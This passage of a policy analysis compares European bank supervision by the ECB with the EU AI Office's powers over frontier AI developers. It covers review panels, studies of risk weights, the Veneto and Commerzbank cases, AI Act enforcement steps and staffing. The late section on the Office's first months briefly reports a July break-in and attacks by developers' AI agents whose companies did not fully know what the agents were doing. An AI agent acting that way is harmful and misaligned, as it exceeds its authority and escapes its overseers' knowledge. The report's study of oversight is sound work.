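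A bank that disagrees has a month to ask the Administrative Board of Review, a panel whose members are independent of the ECB, to examine the decision. The panel gives an opinion, but the Supervisory Board does not have to follow it. The ECB's figures add up to 44 opinions from 2014 to 2025:

| Panel's opinion | Number |
|---|---|
| Keep the decision unchanged | 24 |
| Amend it or improve the reasoning | 10 |
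| Cancel it, with or without a replacement | 2 |
| Request inadmissible | 8 |

The panel has asked for some change in a third of the cases it considered on their merits, but in none of the five in 2025. So few banks use this route that the figures are weak evidence of the quality of the ECB's decisions in general. A bank can also ask the EU's courts to annul a decision, whether or not it has gone to the panel first. Neither kind of appeal automatically suspends the decision.

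### What stays national

National authorities still supervise about 1,800 smaller banking groups, which hold roughly 15% of the system's assets. More than three-quarters of these groups are in Germany and Austria, and many are savings or cooperative banks. Véron notes that Germany's public and cooperative banks had opposed European supervision because they feared less favourable treatment. The €30 billion threshold leaves most of them with their national supervisor, although the ECB issues general instructions for supervising them and can take over the supervision of individual banks. The ECB also grants and withdraws the licences of all banks.

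Parts of the law also differ by country. Some EU banking rules apply directly everywhere, but others are directives, which each state writes into its own law, and the ECB has to apply the national version. The ECB also cannot impose every kind of penalty itself. In 2025 it asked national authorities to open four penalty cases, most of them about breaches of national law.

National authorities set the extra capital buffers that banks must hold against risks to the whole financial system, such as a property boom. The ECB can raise these buffers but not lower them, so the division of power favours strictness.

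The Council of the European Union left consumer protection, payment services and money laundering outside the ECB's remit, although the EU has since set up a separate anti-money-laundering authority. Deposit insurance also remains national. When a large bank fails, a different EU body, the Single Resolution Board, plans how to wind it down or restructure it. But national governments and laws still play a large part in deciding who bears the losses, and Véron considers this part of the system inadequate. A home government may still have to pay for the mistakes of a supervisor it no longer controls, which gives it a reason to keep pressing for influence.

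### What the design depended on

The idea of a European bank supervisor was nearly 40 years old by 2012. In December 1973 a member of an informal club of national supervisors wrote to the others that the club might one day become the nucleus of a European authority. The next year the Bank of France made clear that the club should receive no such powers. More committees followed, but authority over banks stayed national. The treaty clause had been available since the 1990s, but governments had used it only once, in 2010, for a much smaller task. They changed their minds only when a crisis threatened the euro. They still did not agree on common deposit insurance, and Véron doubts that they will complete the system without another crisis.

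The EU could act quickly because the ECB already had legal independence, expert staff and its own money, which a new agency would have had to acquire during the crisis. The ECB also had a reason to want the job, since it was lending heavily to banks whose condition it could not check itself. A new agency would also have had less discretion, because EU case law, known as the Meroni doctrine, limits how much lawmakers can give to an agency that the treaties did not create.

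The treaty clause saved years of negotiation, but governments had to accept its limits. The treaties put the Governing Council in charge of the ECB, so the Supervisory Board can only propose decisions. The European Commission suggested in 2012 that a treaty amendment could remove some of these limits. Countries that wanted a shared AI supervisor beyond the EU would have no such clause and would need a new treaty.

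Finally, the ECB did not have to write the rules it enforced. International standards from the Basel Committee, EU laws based on them and technical standards from the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, already defined what counted as capital and how to measure it. This common rulebook had gaps, but it let the ECB hold 130 banks to the same thresholds before its first day as supervisor. A supervisor of frontier AI developers would have no such thresholds, so it would find it much harder to show that it treated companies from different countries alike.

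## What happened when bank supervision moved to the European level

In November 2014, the ECB began supervising the euro area's larger banks directly, while the smaller ones stayed with their national supervisors. Banks in both groups followed the same rules and often lent to the same companies, so researchers could check whether the banks under the ECB began to behave differently. But those banks are mostly much larger, and large banks also faced new capital demands in those years, so a fair comparison has to separate the effect of the new supervisor from the effect of size.

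### One borrower, two supervisors

The most detailed evidence comes from Germany. In *Supranational Supervision*, Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) used the German central bank's loan register to compare 29 banks that moved to ECB supervision with 14 that did not. They concentrated on companies that borrowed from at least one bank in each group, because a change in a company's own prospects should have affected its rating at banks in both groups.

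All 43 banks used their own models to set risk weights, which determine how much of a loan counts towards the total that a bank's capital must cover. If a bank must hold capital worth 10% of that total, a €100 million loan ties up €4.7 million of capital at a risk weight of 47%, about the average at the ECB's banks beforehand, and €5.4 million at 54%. Supervisors can demand more cautious models, so a bank with a lenient supervisor can hold much less capital without anyone breaking a rule.

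After the ECB took over supervision, risk weights for the same borrower rose by 7.1 percentage points at the banks it supervised, relative to other banks. Loss rates on these loans did not rise as well, so the banks were probably rating loans of similar risk more cautiously.

When German authorities supervised all 43 banks, the larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than the smaller ones for the same borrower, even though they lost more on the loans. This gap disappeared under the ECB. Banks with heavy losses had received no special treatment from the German authorities. Haselmann and colleagues conclude that the supervisors had acted out of self-interest, perhaps because large banks can lobby harder and offer better jobs, rather than out of concern for the local economy. But I'd expect the same pattern from a supervisor that wanted to protect national champions or found large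 banks' models too complicated to challenge.

The main weakness is the comparison group, which contains only 14 banks, with average assets of €24 billion against €205 billion at the banks that moved to European supervision. Haselmann and colleagues ran several checks to address this. The effect remained when they left out every bank with more than €50 billion in assets. They found no change when they applied a made-up threshold of €15 billion to only the banks that had stayed under national supervision.

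A shortage of staff at the ECB provided another check. Four months after the ECB began supervising banks, its managers asked for 117 more permanent posts. In the meantime, German officials made up most of the teams for the smaller and simpler banks, often with only a leader from the ECB. When Haselmann and colleagues left these banks out, the rise in risk weights was 8.4 points rather than 7.1. Among banks of similar size and complexity, they also found higher risk weights where subsidiaries elsewhere in the euro area had brought more foreign supervisors onto the team. Both results suggest that it mattered who did the supervising.

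Equal treatment may have come with less knowledge of the banks. A good risk model rates borrowers who later default as riskier than those who repay. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the models of banks under national supervision improved from 0.52 to 0.58, while those of the larger banks under the ECB fell from 0.63 to 0.61. Haselmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the ECB knew less about its banks than the national authorities had. But the drop is small, and the ECB's banks still had the better models. The scores also measure what the banks knew, which is only a rough guide to what their supervisors knew.

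### Where the risky loans went

When a company borrowed from both groups of German banks, those under the ECB also cut their lending to it by about 10% relative to the other banks, and they cut most for risky borrowers. Their total lending hardly fell, but the smaller banks expanded quickly and took on more of the risky business. Companies that had borrowed only from banks under the ECB later had 4% to 5% lower sales and 2.5% fewer employees than similar companies that had borrowed only from the other banks.

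This may or may not have made the system safer. A small bank is easier to wind down than a large one, but it may also be worse at judging risky loans, and here it had the more lenient supervisor. Any threshold that decides who gets the strict supervisor creates a reason to move risky business to where supervision is more lenient.

*Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2019) looks for similar effects across Europe. It combines loan registers from 15 countries, with more than 280 million observations between June 2012 and December 2017. Like the German study, it compares lending to the same company by banks under different supervisors. It measures a company's risk by the share of its borrowing that was more than 90 days overdue.

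ECB supervision reduced credit to companies with many overdue loans. For a company whose record of overdue loans was one standard deviation worse, credit fell by about 8% in countries that the debt crisis had hit hard, such as Italy and Spain, and by about 5% elsewhere. Companies with no overdue loans got more credit, by 11% to 15% in the December 2020 version of the paper. Some of the lending that banks cut may only have kept failing companies in business.

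Two checks make it less likely that bank size explains these results. The cut in risky lending was similar when Altavilla and colleagues compared only the three smallest ECB banks in each country with the three largest banks that had stayed under national supervision. They found no such change in the Czech Republic and Romania, which did not join the system. But confidentiality rules let them publish results only for groups of countries, so outsiders cannot tell whether one country accounts for most of the effect. Three of the four researchers worked at the ECB.

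They have been less consistent about the cause. In 2019 they credited the ECB's larger and better-qualified staff and rejected the idea that its different incentives mattered. A year later, Altavilla and colleagues instead pointed to weak national institutions and the largest banks' importance to the financial system. *Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2024) includes staff, incentives and institutions among the causes. This uncertainty matters for anyone who wants to copy the design. If better staff made the difference, a government could get much of the benefit by paying its own supervisors more, but if incentives did, it would have to give up control of supervision.

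Banks began to adjust before the ECB took over their supervision. Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes (2016), in *The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism in Europe*, compared the annual accounts of 103 banks that were about to move to ECB supervision with those of 233 that were not. By 2013, banks could work out which group they belonged to, and from that year loan growth in the first group fell by about 4.5 to 5 percentage points relative to the second. Their equity also rose by about 0.7 percentage points as a share of assets, because they lent less rather than because they raised new money.

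These banks were also preparing for the 2014 balance-sheet review, so it is hard to separate their fear of the review from their fear of a stricter supervisor. Fiordelisi and colleagues argue that the best-capitalised banks had little to fear from the review but cut their lending about as much as the rest. I don't think their numbers support this very well. Their central estimate for the best-capitalised banks is close to no cut, with a margin of error too wide to rule out the average cut. Size is also a problem, because the study covers banks of all sizes and those bound for the ECB were typically almost 20 times as large as the others. When they matched each ECB-bound bank with the closest of the others in size, the fall in lending remained, but the rise in capital was no longer statistically significant.

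The SSM was originally meant to stop weak banks from damaging their governments' finances. Cuadros-Solas, Salvador and Suárez (2023) find that countries had better credit ratings after their largest banks moved to supranational supervision, particularly where banks were more stable. But the ECB was calming the bond markets in other ways in the same years, so the change in supervision probably explains only part of the improvement.

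I think the evidence that the ECB was stricter with large banks is fairly good. It is much harder to say whether this made bank failures rarer, because few large banks fail in any decade.

### When governments wanted a different outcome

Ministers seldom care how a bank rates a loan, but they care a great deal when a bank is about to fail or an unwelcome buyer appears. Those cases are therefore a better test of political insulation, the barriers that keep governments from steering a supervisor's individual decisions.

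#### The Veneto banks

Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca, two regional banks in north-eastern Italy, had been short of capital in the 2014 review and continued to lose money. On 23 June 2017 the ECB declared both failing or likely to fail. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that handles failing banks, then decided that neither was important enough to need the European procedure, and left them to Italian insolvency law.

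The Italian government wanted to protect savers and local businesses. Under the European procedure, creditors would have had to bear heavy losses before any public money could be used, and Italian households owned many bank bonds. Within two days the government issued a decree that liquidated both banks and sold their healthy parts to Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank, for €1. The state provided about €4.8 billion in cash and guarantees of up to €12 billion. Shareholders and junior bondholders lost their money, but senior bondholders did not.

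The European Commission had to approve the state aid, and did so because Italy argued that the failures would seriously harm the regional economy. Yet the same banks had been judged not important enough for the European procedure. The two tests are legally different, and each decision may have been defensible, but together they led to a public rescue, which the common rules had been written to prevent.

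National governments do not always step in. Earlier the same month, the ECB declared Spain's Banco Popular failing, and the Single Resolution Board sold it overnight to Santander, also for €1. Shareholders and junior creditors bore the losses, and Spanish taxpayers paid nothing.

#### NordLB

NordLB is a bank in Hanover owned mainly by the state of Lower Saxony, along with the state of Saxony-Anhalt and regional savings banks. It passed the 2014 review but lost about €2 billion in 2016 and €2.4 billion in 2018, largely on shipping loans. By early 2019 its capital had fallen below what the ECB required.

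The ECB wanted a credible plan to restore that capital. Two American investment firms, Cerberus and Centerbridge, offered to buy a stake. The owners preferred to keep the bank publicly owned, and the two states and Germany's savings banks put together a package worth about €3.6 billion. In December 2019 the Commission ruled that this was not state aid, because a private investor might have accepted the same terms.

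Here the government acted as an owner. It could pay to meet the ECB's requirements, so it did not need to persuade the ECB to lower them. The ECB got a better-capitalised bank, and Lower Saxony kept a regional lender that a private buyer might have shrunk or broken up. It is not a bank supervisor's job to decide whether taxpayers got a good deal.

#### UniCredit's two targets

UniCredit, one of Italy's largest banks, offered about €10 billion in shares for its Milan rival Banco BPM in November 2024. The Italian government was thought to prefer a merger between Banco BPM and Monte dei Paschi di Siena, which it had rescued in 2017 and was returning to private owners. The ECB gave UniCredit the permissions it needed.

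In April 2025 the Italian government used its "golden power", a law that lets it block takeovers or attach conditions to them on national security grounds. It told UniCredit to leave Russia almost entirely within nine months and to keep up certain lending and investment in Italy. An Italian court struck down parts of the order in July, and the Commission warned that the order might breach EU merger law. UniCredit withdrew its offer that month anyway, blaming the uncertainty. In November 2025, four months after the withdrawal, the Commission began formal proceedings against Italy over the use of the law in banking.

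In Germany, UniCredit wanted to take over Commerzbank. The German government had rescued the bank during the financial crisis, and in September 2024 the government sold some of its shares. UniCredit bought all of them and revealed that it had been building a larger stake. The government stopped selling and kept its remaining 12%. Chancellor Olaf Scholz and his successor, Friedrich Merz, both objected to an unfriendly takeover. Commerzbank is an important lender to medium-sized German companies, and its staff feared for their jobs.

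In March 2025 the ECB allowed UniCredit to own up to 29.9% of Commerzbank, and by the end of that year UniCredit held about 26% directly. The German government kept its own shares and made clear that it would be hostile to a buyer, but it did not use a formal veto. Such hostility can matter a lot in banking, which depends on political goodwill.

#### What the governments kept

The ECB remained independent in matters under its authority, and no government overturned its decisions in any of these cases. Italy could not stop it from declaring the Veneto banks to be failing, and Lower Saxony could not make it accept a bank with too little capital.

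The governments used powers they had never handed over to the European level. Italy and the German states spent public money, and Italy also relied on its insolvency and takeover laws. Germany used its position as a shareholder. The ECB's approval of a takeover means only that the supervisor does not object, so it does not protect the takeover from a state that objects.

These are some of the best-known disputes, and governments probably accept many other decisions without objecting. But even occasional rescues can weaken the supervisor. If investors expect the state to protect them, they will lend to a risky bank at low interest rates, and the supervisor will get less help from creditors in restraining it.

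### The case against copying the SSM

Critics object less to European supervision of large banks than to extending it to other industries. Gauci's *The SSM Is Not a Panacea* responds to plans for the EU's securities markets authority, ESMA, to supervise large crypto companies. Gauci is a managing partner at a firm in Malta, a small country that has licensed several such companies and would lose authority over them.

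Gauci accepts that the SSM largely succeeded in weakening the link between banks and governments, but he does not think common rules require a common enforcer. He thinks the SSM has made supervision more bureaucratic and slower to adapt, and has moved it too far from people who know the local market. The German evidence on risk models gives the last complaint some support.

Gauci also sees a problem of accountability. National parliaments played little part in creating the SSM, and nobody formally tested whether a less drastic change would have been enough. The law sets most of the criteria for which banks count as significant, so his claim that the ECB has discretion over this is only partly right. A fairer complaint might be that responsibility is hard to trace when several bodies are involved. A Veneto saver could blame the ECB, the Single Resolution Board, the Commission or the Italian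 government, and each could point to a decision that another had made.

Gauci thinks central supervision makes sense where firms can gamble at the public's expense, uniform treatment is essential and countries share the cost of failure. He thinks most innovative sectors do not meet these conditions. He would rather have national authorities review one another's work, set joint priorities and act together, an approach he calls "convergence without unification". But Europe's bank supervisors tried much of this before 2012 and still protected their own countries' banks.

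In *One market, one supervision*, ECB staff members Carmassi, Dumora Lemaire and colleagues count 52 national authorities in the EU that supervise financial firms, organised in 16 different ways. A company that operates in several countries may have to satisfy many of them, and there may be none that sees all of its risks. A single supervisor could therefore reduce bureaucracy for such a company, even if it seems more bureaucratic to a company that operates only in its home country.

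Carmassi and colleagues want to centralise only some supervision. By their estimate, about 40% of the institutions that settle securities trades or guarantee their completion would come under EU supervision. Most asset managers would keep their national supervisor. For crypto companies, they recommend EU supervision of the whole sector, because these companies work across borders from the beginning and change quickly. Gauci regards innovation as a reason to keep supervision local, whereas the ECB's staff think a fast-moving, cross-border industry needs a central supervisor from the start.

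I find the ECB staff more convincing on firms that sell the same service everywhere, since no national authority has much local knowledge of them. Gauci has the better argument about incentives, because the ECB has a stake in the reputation of central supervision and much of the case for extending that supervision comes from people who work there.

The cost in fees is easier to judge. The ECB's fees for 2025 were roughly €26 per €1 million of bank assets it supervised. This does not include what banks spend on answering the ECB's questions, or the loans that cautious banks decide not to make. The German study suggests that the lost lending can be noticeable for companies that depend on a few large banks.

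### What carries over to AI

The ECB can respond to many different concerns about a bank by ordering it to hold more capital. Compliance is easy to check, and the extra capital absorbs losses whatever their cause. An AI supervisor has no equivalent tool. It could require more testing, tighter security or a delay, but there is no agreed way to measure these on a common scale, and none of them offers general protection if the supervisor has misjudged the danger.

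The ECB also has leverage because banks need its approval to open and to make many later decisions. Developers generally do not need a licence to train a frontier AI model. Unless lawmakers introduced a similar approval requirement, an AI supervisor would have to find problems and then prove them while the company carried on.

Banking also has far more recorded outcomes than frontier AI. Germany's loan register dates from 1993, and every year thousands of borrowers repay or default. Haselmann and colleagues could therefore show that large banks had been too optimistic. Frontier developers have produced a small number of very different models, and the harms that worry people most have been rare or have not happened. If a developer says that its model has a 1% chance of enabling a catastrophe, and no catastrophe follows, we learn very little about whether 1% was right.

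Leniency would be hard to detect in AI developers' assessments of their models. The German study could compare two banks' ratings of the same borrower, but two developers don't normally assess the same model. A supervisor could create a similar comparison by having separate teams test one model without seeing each other's results. Large disagreements would show where the results depended mostly on judgement, but not which team was right.

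There are also very few frontier developers, perhaps half a dozen. Even with 14 banks in the comparison group, it was difficult to separate the effect of the supervisor from that of bank size. If one supervisor oversaw every frontier developer, there would be no comparison group. People would have to judge the supervisor mostly by its reasoning and by individual cases, and supporters and critics could disagree for years.

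An AI supervisor would need few teams because there are few companies to supervise, but it might struggle to staff them. The ECB could borrow experienced people from national authorities, but there are no long-established authorities for AI, and the people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the developers.

Euro-area governments gave up control of supervision in return for shared support for their banks. AI developers have no deposit insurance, and no one is offering them a shared rescue fund. By Gauci's test, the case for a central AI supervisor therefore looks weaker than the case for a central bank supervisor. But I think his test overlooks that a dangerous model can harm people in other countries directly, without first affecting anyone's budget.

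The movement of risky loans in Germany is a more worrying precedent. A size threshold works reasonably well for banks, because a small bank usually does less damage when it fails. It might work badly for AI if a smaller developer can build or copy a model with the same dangerous abilities and so cause as much harm. Strict supervision of the largest developers could then push some of the riskiest work to companies that nobody is watching closely, or out of the supervisor's territory.

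A treaty that transferred only supervision would also leave governments with many of the powers they used in the banking cases. They could still buy shares in a developer, give it contracts or refuse to let a foreign company buy it. The EU's 2019 regulation on foreign investment already lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that governments may consider when screening takeovers. Defence ministries also buy from developers, which gives governments an interest in these companies that they rarely have in a regional bank.

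## The EU AI Office compared with a bank supervisor

The European Union's AI Office can already give orders to frontier AI developers in all 27 member states. It is part of the digital policy department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and no national authority shares that job. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so by December it had held them for only four months.

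The AI Office makes no legal decisions in its own name. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* defines every reference in the Act to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so a formal order to a developer is a Commission decision. The 27 commissioners, one from each member state, normally take major decisions such as fines together, by simple majority if they vote. They can authorise a single commissioner or a senior official to sign more routine measures, such as requests for information.

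### Models and the products built on them

The Act distinguishes between models, such as GPT-6 Astra, and systems, such as ChatGPT, the product people use. The original Act gave the Commission sole authority over the rules for models. An amending law, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and widened the Commission's authority over systems.

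Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office is now the only supervisor of an AI system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying model. This rule has exceptions for critical infrastructure, the courts, products with their own EU safety laws, and some systems that banks, police forces and border authorities provide. The Office is also the only supervisor of AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the start of this exclusive supervision to 2 August 2026.

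If ChatGPT failed to tell users that they were talking to a machine, the AI Office would deal with it. If a Spanish company built a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model, a Spanish authority would supervise the tool and the AI Office would supervise the model. If the Spanish authority could not get information it needed about the model from OpenAI, it could ask the AI Office, which would have 30 days to hand over whatever it considered relevant.

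The AI Act lets the AI Office, rather than the home regulator, decide whether to act. Ireland leads on data protection complaints about ChatGPT but has no such role under the Act. A national authority that suspects ChatGPT of breaching the Act can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act, and it must give reasons if it refuses. It must notify a national authority before it bans a system from that country's market, but it does not need the authority's consent.

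### From a question to a fine

The duties of model providers took effect in August 2025, a year before the enforcement powers, and AI Office staff spent that year discussing with developers how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission calls these informal talks "technical compliance dialogues" and still prefers to start with them. They are the part of the AI Office's work that most resembles bank supervision, because they can continue when no one suspects a breach.

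The first formal power is the request for information. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a model provider for its safety documentation and anything else needed to judge compliance. The request must state a purpose and a deadline, and the provider must answer. Under the softer rules for AI systems, Mondaq explains, the Commission can send a "simple" request that a company may ignore, although any answer it gives must be correct.

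If the answers are not enough, Article 92 allows a *model evaluation*, in which the AI Office or outside experts test the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that a warning from the Office's scientific advisers can also trigger one. Before August 2026, the Commission had to rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily. In May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model. Anthropic had made no such offer for its Mythos model after four or five meetings with the Commission, although the British AI Security Institute had already tested that model.

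Under the regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can now demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and access to the computers that run it. It can ask for everything the developer's own employees can see, and more. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, so that the company cannot tailor its behaviour to the test. In principle, an evaluator could learn at least as much about a model as an ECB inspector learns about a bank's risk formulas.

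Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to meet its duties under the Act. The Commission can also require the provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern about harm on a European scale. This second power matters for the comparison with banks because it lets the Commission act on a danger without first proving that the company broke a rule. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

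The same article allows *market restrictions*. The Commission can limit a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from sale or order a recall. Normally this would follow the earlier steps, which could take months. In urgent cases the Commission can impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include an order that keeps a model off the market, which is the closest the AI Office comes to being able to delay a launch. To impose interim measures, the Commission needs initial evidence of a breach and a pressing public interest, such as a threat of serious harm to health.

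The last power is the *fine*, under Article 101. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, and one with €100 million up to €15 million. The same ceiling applies to a model provider that ignores a request for information or refuses access for an evaluation. The 1% ceiling that some summaries give for false or incomplete answers comes from the rules for AI systems, not models.

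Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the full file if they agree to keep it confidential. These steps protect the developer, but the time they take makes a fine a poor response to a danger that is growing week by week.

Older models get more time. Those on the EU market before August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027.

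### The Scientific Panel and the AI Board

The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts. It had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser.

The panel's strongest tool is the *qualified alert*, under Article 90. If its members suspect that a model poses a specific risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk category, they can send the AI Office a reasoned warning. The Commission then informs the member states and may use any of its powers over models. If the panel had reason to think Larkfield's new model could help people attack hospital networks, an alert would make the problem awkward for the Commission to ignore, but the Commission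 would not have to test the model.

The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf. National authorities can ask the panel for help with their own cases, but according to Springlex's *Article 14 Requests for support by market surveillance authorities* (2025), the AI Office decides whether the help is necessary. The panel's influence therefore depends heavily on Commission officials.

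The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, advises the Commission and coordinates national authorities. The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, but the Board does not vote on orders to developers. National authorities hold most of the votes on the ECB's Supervisory Board, so a home regulator has more formal influence over a banking decision than over an AI one.

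The AI Office can also learn about problems from employees, who can report their company through a secure whistleblower tool. Businesses that build products on another company's model can complain about its developer (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). These businesses may notice faults that the developer has missed, but they depend on the developer and may hesitate to complain.

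### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Office had sent requests to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

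One set of letters asked leading developers how they secured their models, whether outside experts tested them and how they monitored them after release. The other asked about copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks. Mätzler says the letters were titled "Simple request for information", the Act's term for voluntary requests about systems. But Article 91 requires model providers to answer, so recipients would have been unwise to treat the letters as voluntary. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, all the companies that received the safety questions replied.

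By then, the July break-in by OpenAI's agents had made the requests more urgent. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. It also reports that the Commission was still building secure environments in which to test models. The Commission already had the right to demand models, and in the meantime it could appoint outside experts or work on the developer's own computers.

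In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, called this an investigation. That was probably too strong, because in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, still described an investigation as a possible next step. Lawyers also disagree about how far the Act applies in these cases.

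On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that both had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

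Nearly four months after the July break-in, the regulator was still asking how many incidents there had been. If the companies did not know either, better reporting rules would not have helped much. A supervisor whose staff regularly followed a developer's security work might have seen the gaps in the developer's monitoring earlier, but no regulator has yet tried this with a frontier developer.

An EU ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December. National authorities and the AI Office share responsibility for enforcing it. The Commission wrote to Google, Apple and Meta the same day under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The maximum fine for breaking the ban is 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum for a developer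 that neglects the risks of its most capable model.

By early December the Commission had not announced a compulsory evaluation, a market restriction or a fine under the rules for models. Four months is a short time, and the ECB also settles most matters without using its strongest powers, but banks know that it has used them.

### How many people do the work

Published staff figures for the AI Office count different things. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. That may be the same unit at another date, or a count that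 leaves out some kinds of staff. The whole AI Office is larger and also has to promote the use of AI in Europe.

With perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, 40 people would come to about seven for each, if they had no other work. The ECB has well over a thousand people in supervision for 112 banking groups, or at least nine for each. The full gap is larger, because national authorities add their own staff to the ECB's teams, while no national authority lends the AI Office a permanent team for each developer. The AI Office's experts also have to work out how to test frontier models.

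### The two supervisors side by side

| | AI Office | Single Supervisory Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Legal independence | Part of the Commission, with no separate legal identity | The treaties protect the ECB's independence |
| Funding | Mainly the EU budget; can recover costs in cases of non-compliance by systems | Annual fees from banks, €689.8 million in 2025 |
| Staff per firm | About seven safety staff per frontier developer, on a generous count | At least nine ECB staff per group, plus national staff, in a dedicated team |
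| On-site access | Inspections for systems only, at premises in the EU; technical access to models | Inspections of any supervised bank, without warning to the bank |
| Power to stop an activity | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU; no licence to revoke | Can restrict business and withdraw the bank's licence |
| Appeals | EU courts | An internal review panel and the EU courts |

The treaties also forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, which gives the AI Office some protection from national pressure. But the commissioners who would approve a fine also propose laws, negotiate trade agreements and need governments' support. They would have to balance an order against a developer with these other concerns, which is one reason for proposals to move the work to an independent agency. However, the Commission can exercise wide discretion because the treaties created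 it, while the Meroni doctrine would limit a new agency's discretion.

Funding affects how quickly the AI Office can grow. The ECB can raise its fees when supervision costs more, but the AI Office has to compete for a share of the EU budget and for permission to hire. The ECB's supervision costs about €6 million a year for each banking group it supervises directly, including specialists and shared work. At the same rate, supervising six frontier developers would cost about €36 million a year, which is small for companies with billions in revenue. Fees could pay for permanent teams, but they would not make it easier to persuade experts to leave better-paid jobs.

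When inspecting an AI system such as ChatGPT, Commission officials can enter the company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, under rules much like those for ECB inspections. Articles 91 to 93, which cover the models themselves, let the Commission demand a model's weights but give it no power to enter the developer's premises. Officials might learn something useful about a model while inspecting a system, but only at premises in the EU, and most frontier research happens elsewhere.

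The lack of a licence matters most before a model reaches the market. A developer can train a model and use it internally without the AI Office's permission. The office's clearest power is to restrict a model's availability in the EU, which gives it leverage over a launch but much less over a model the company already uses for research on its own servers.

Developers have fewer places to appeal than banks do, because the AI Office has no equivalent of the ECB's review panel. They can appeal directly to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A case can take years, and an appeal does not automatically suspend the decision. The delay is tolerable for a fine, since a company that wins gets its money back. But if the Commission orders a model withdrawn, a victory two years later would be worth little because the model would be out of date. In practice, the company's early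 request for a judge to suspend the order until the case ends would matter most.

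## Who inspects and who decides

The AI Office cannot enter the building where a developer trained its model, so much of what it knows has to come from the developer, national bodies or outside experts. Economists call a similar arrangement in banking "hub-and-spoke supervision", in which a central body makes decisions but relies on local authorities for information. Local officials speak the language and know the company, but they can put less effort into gathering information if they expect the central body to do something they oppose.

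### How divided supervision can fail

Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2017), in *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, built a mathematical model of this problem with three players: a bank, a local supervisor who inspects it, and a central supervisor who decides what to do about the findings.

The bank invests €1, of which a share *k* is its owners' capital and the rest is insured deposits. It chooses *q*, the chance that its investments succeed. Success pays *R* − *cq*/2, where *R* and *c* are fixed, so safer investments pay less when they succeed. If the investments fail, the owners lose their capital and the deposit insurer repays the depositors. Because the owners do not bear the losses on deposits, they take too much risk. An unsupervised bank chooses *q* = (*R* − (1 − *k*))/*c*, so banks with more capital choose safer investments.

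At the same time, the local supervisor chooses its effort *e*, the probability that an inspection reveals the bank's capital and investments. The cost of effort rises with the square of *e*. Either supervisor needs this evidence before it can try to take over the bank, wipe out its owners and make its investments safer. The bank may fight the attempt in court or through lobbying.

A takeover costs the supervisor *A*, which might represent embarrassment or the loss of a national champion. If the bank fails, each euro of deposits that needs repaying costs the supervisor *ψ*. The supervisor therefore tolerates some risk and intervenes only if *q* is below (*R* + (1 − *k*)(*ψ* − 1) − √(2*cA*))/*c*. Banks with plenty of capital meet this standard anyway. Those with somewhat less make their investments just safe enough to comply. Those with the least capital ignore the standard and hope that nobody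 catches them.

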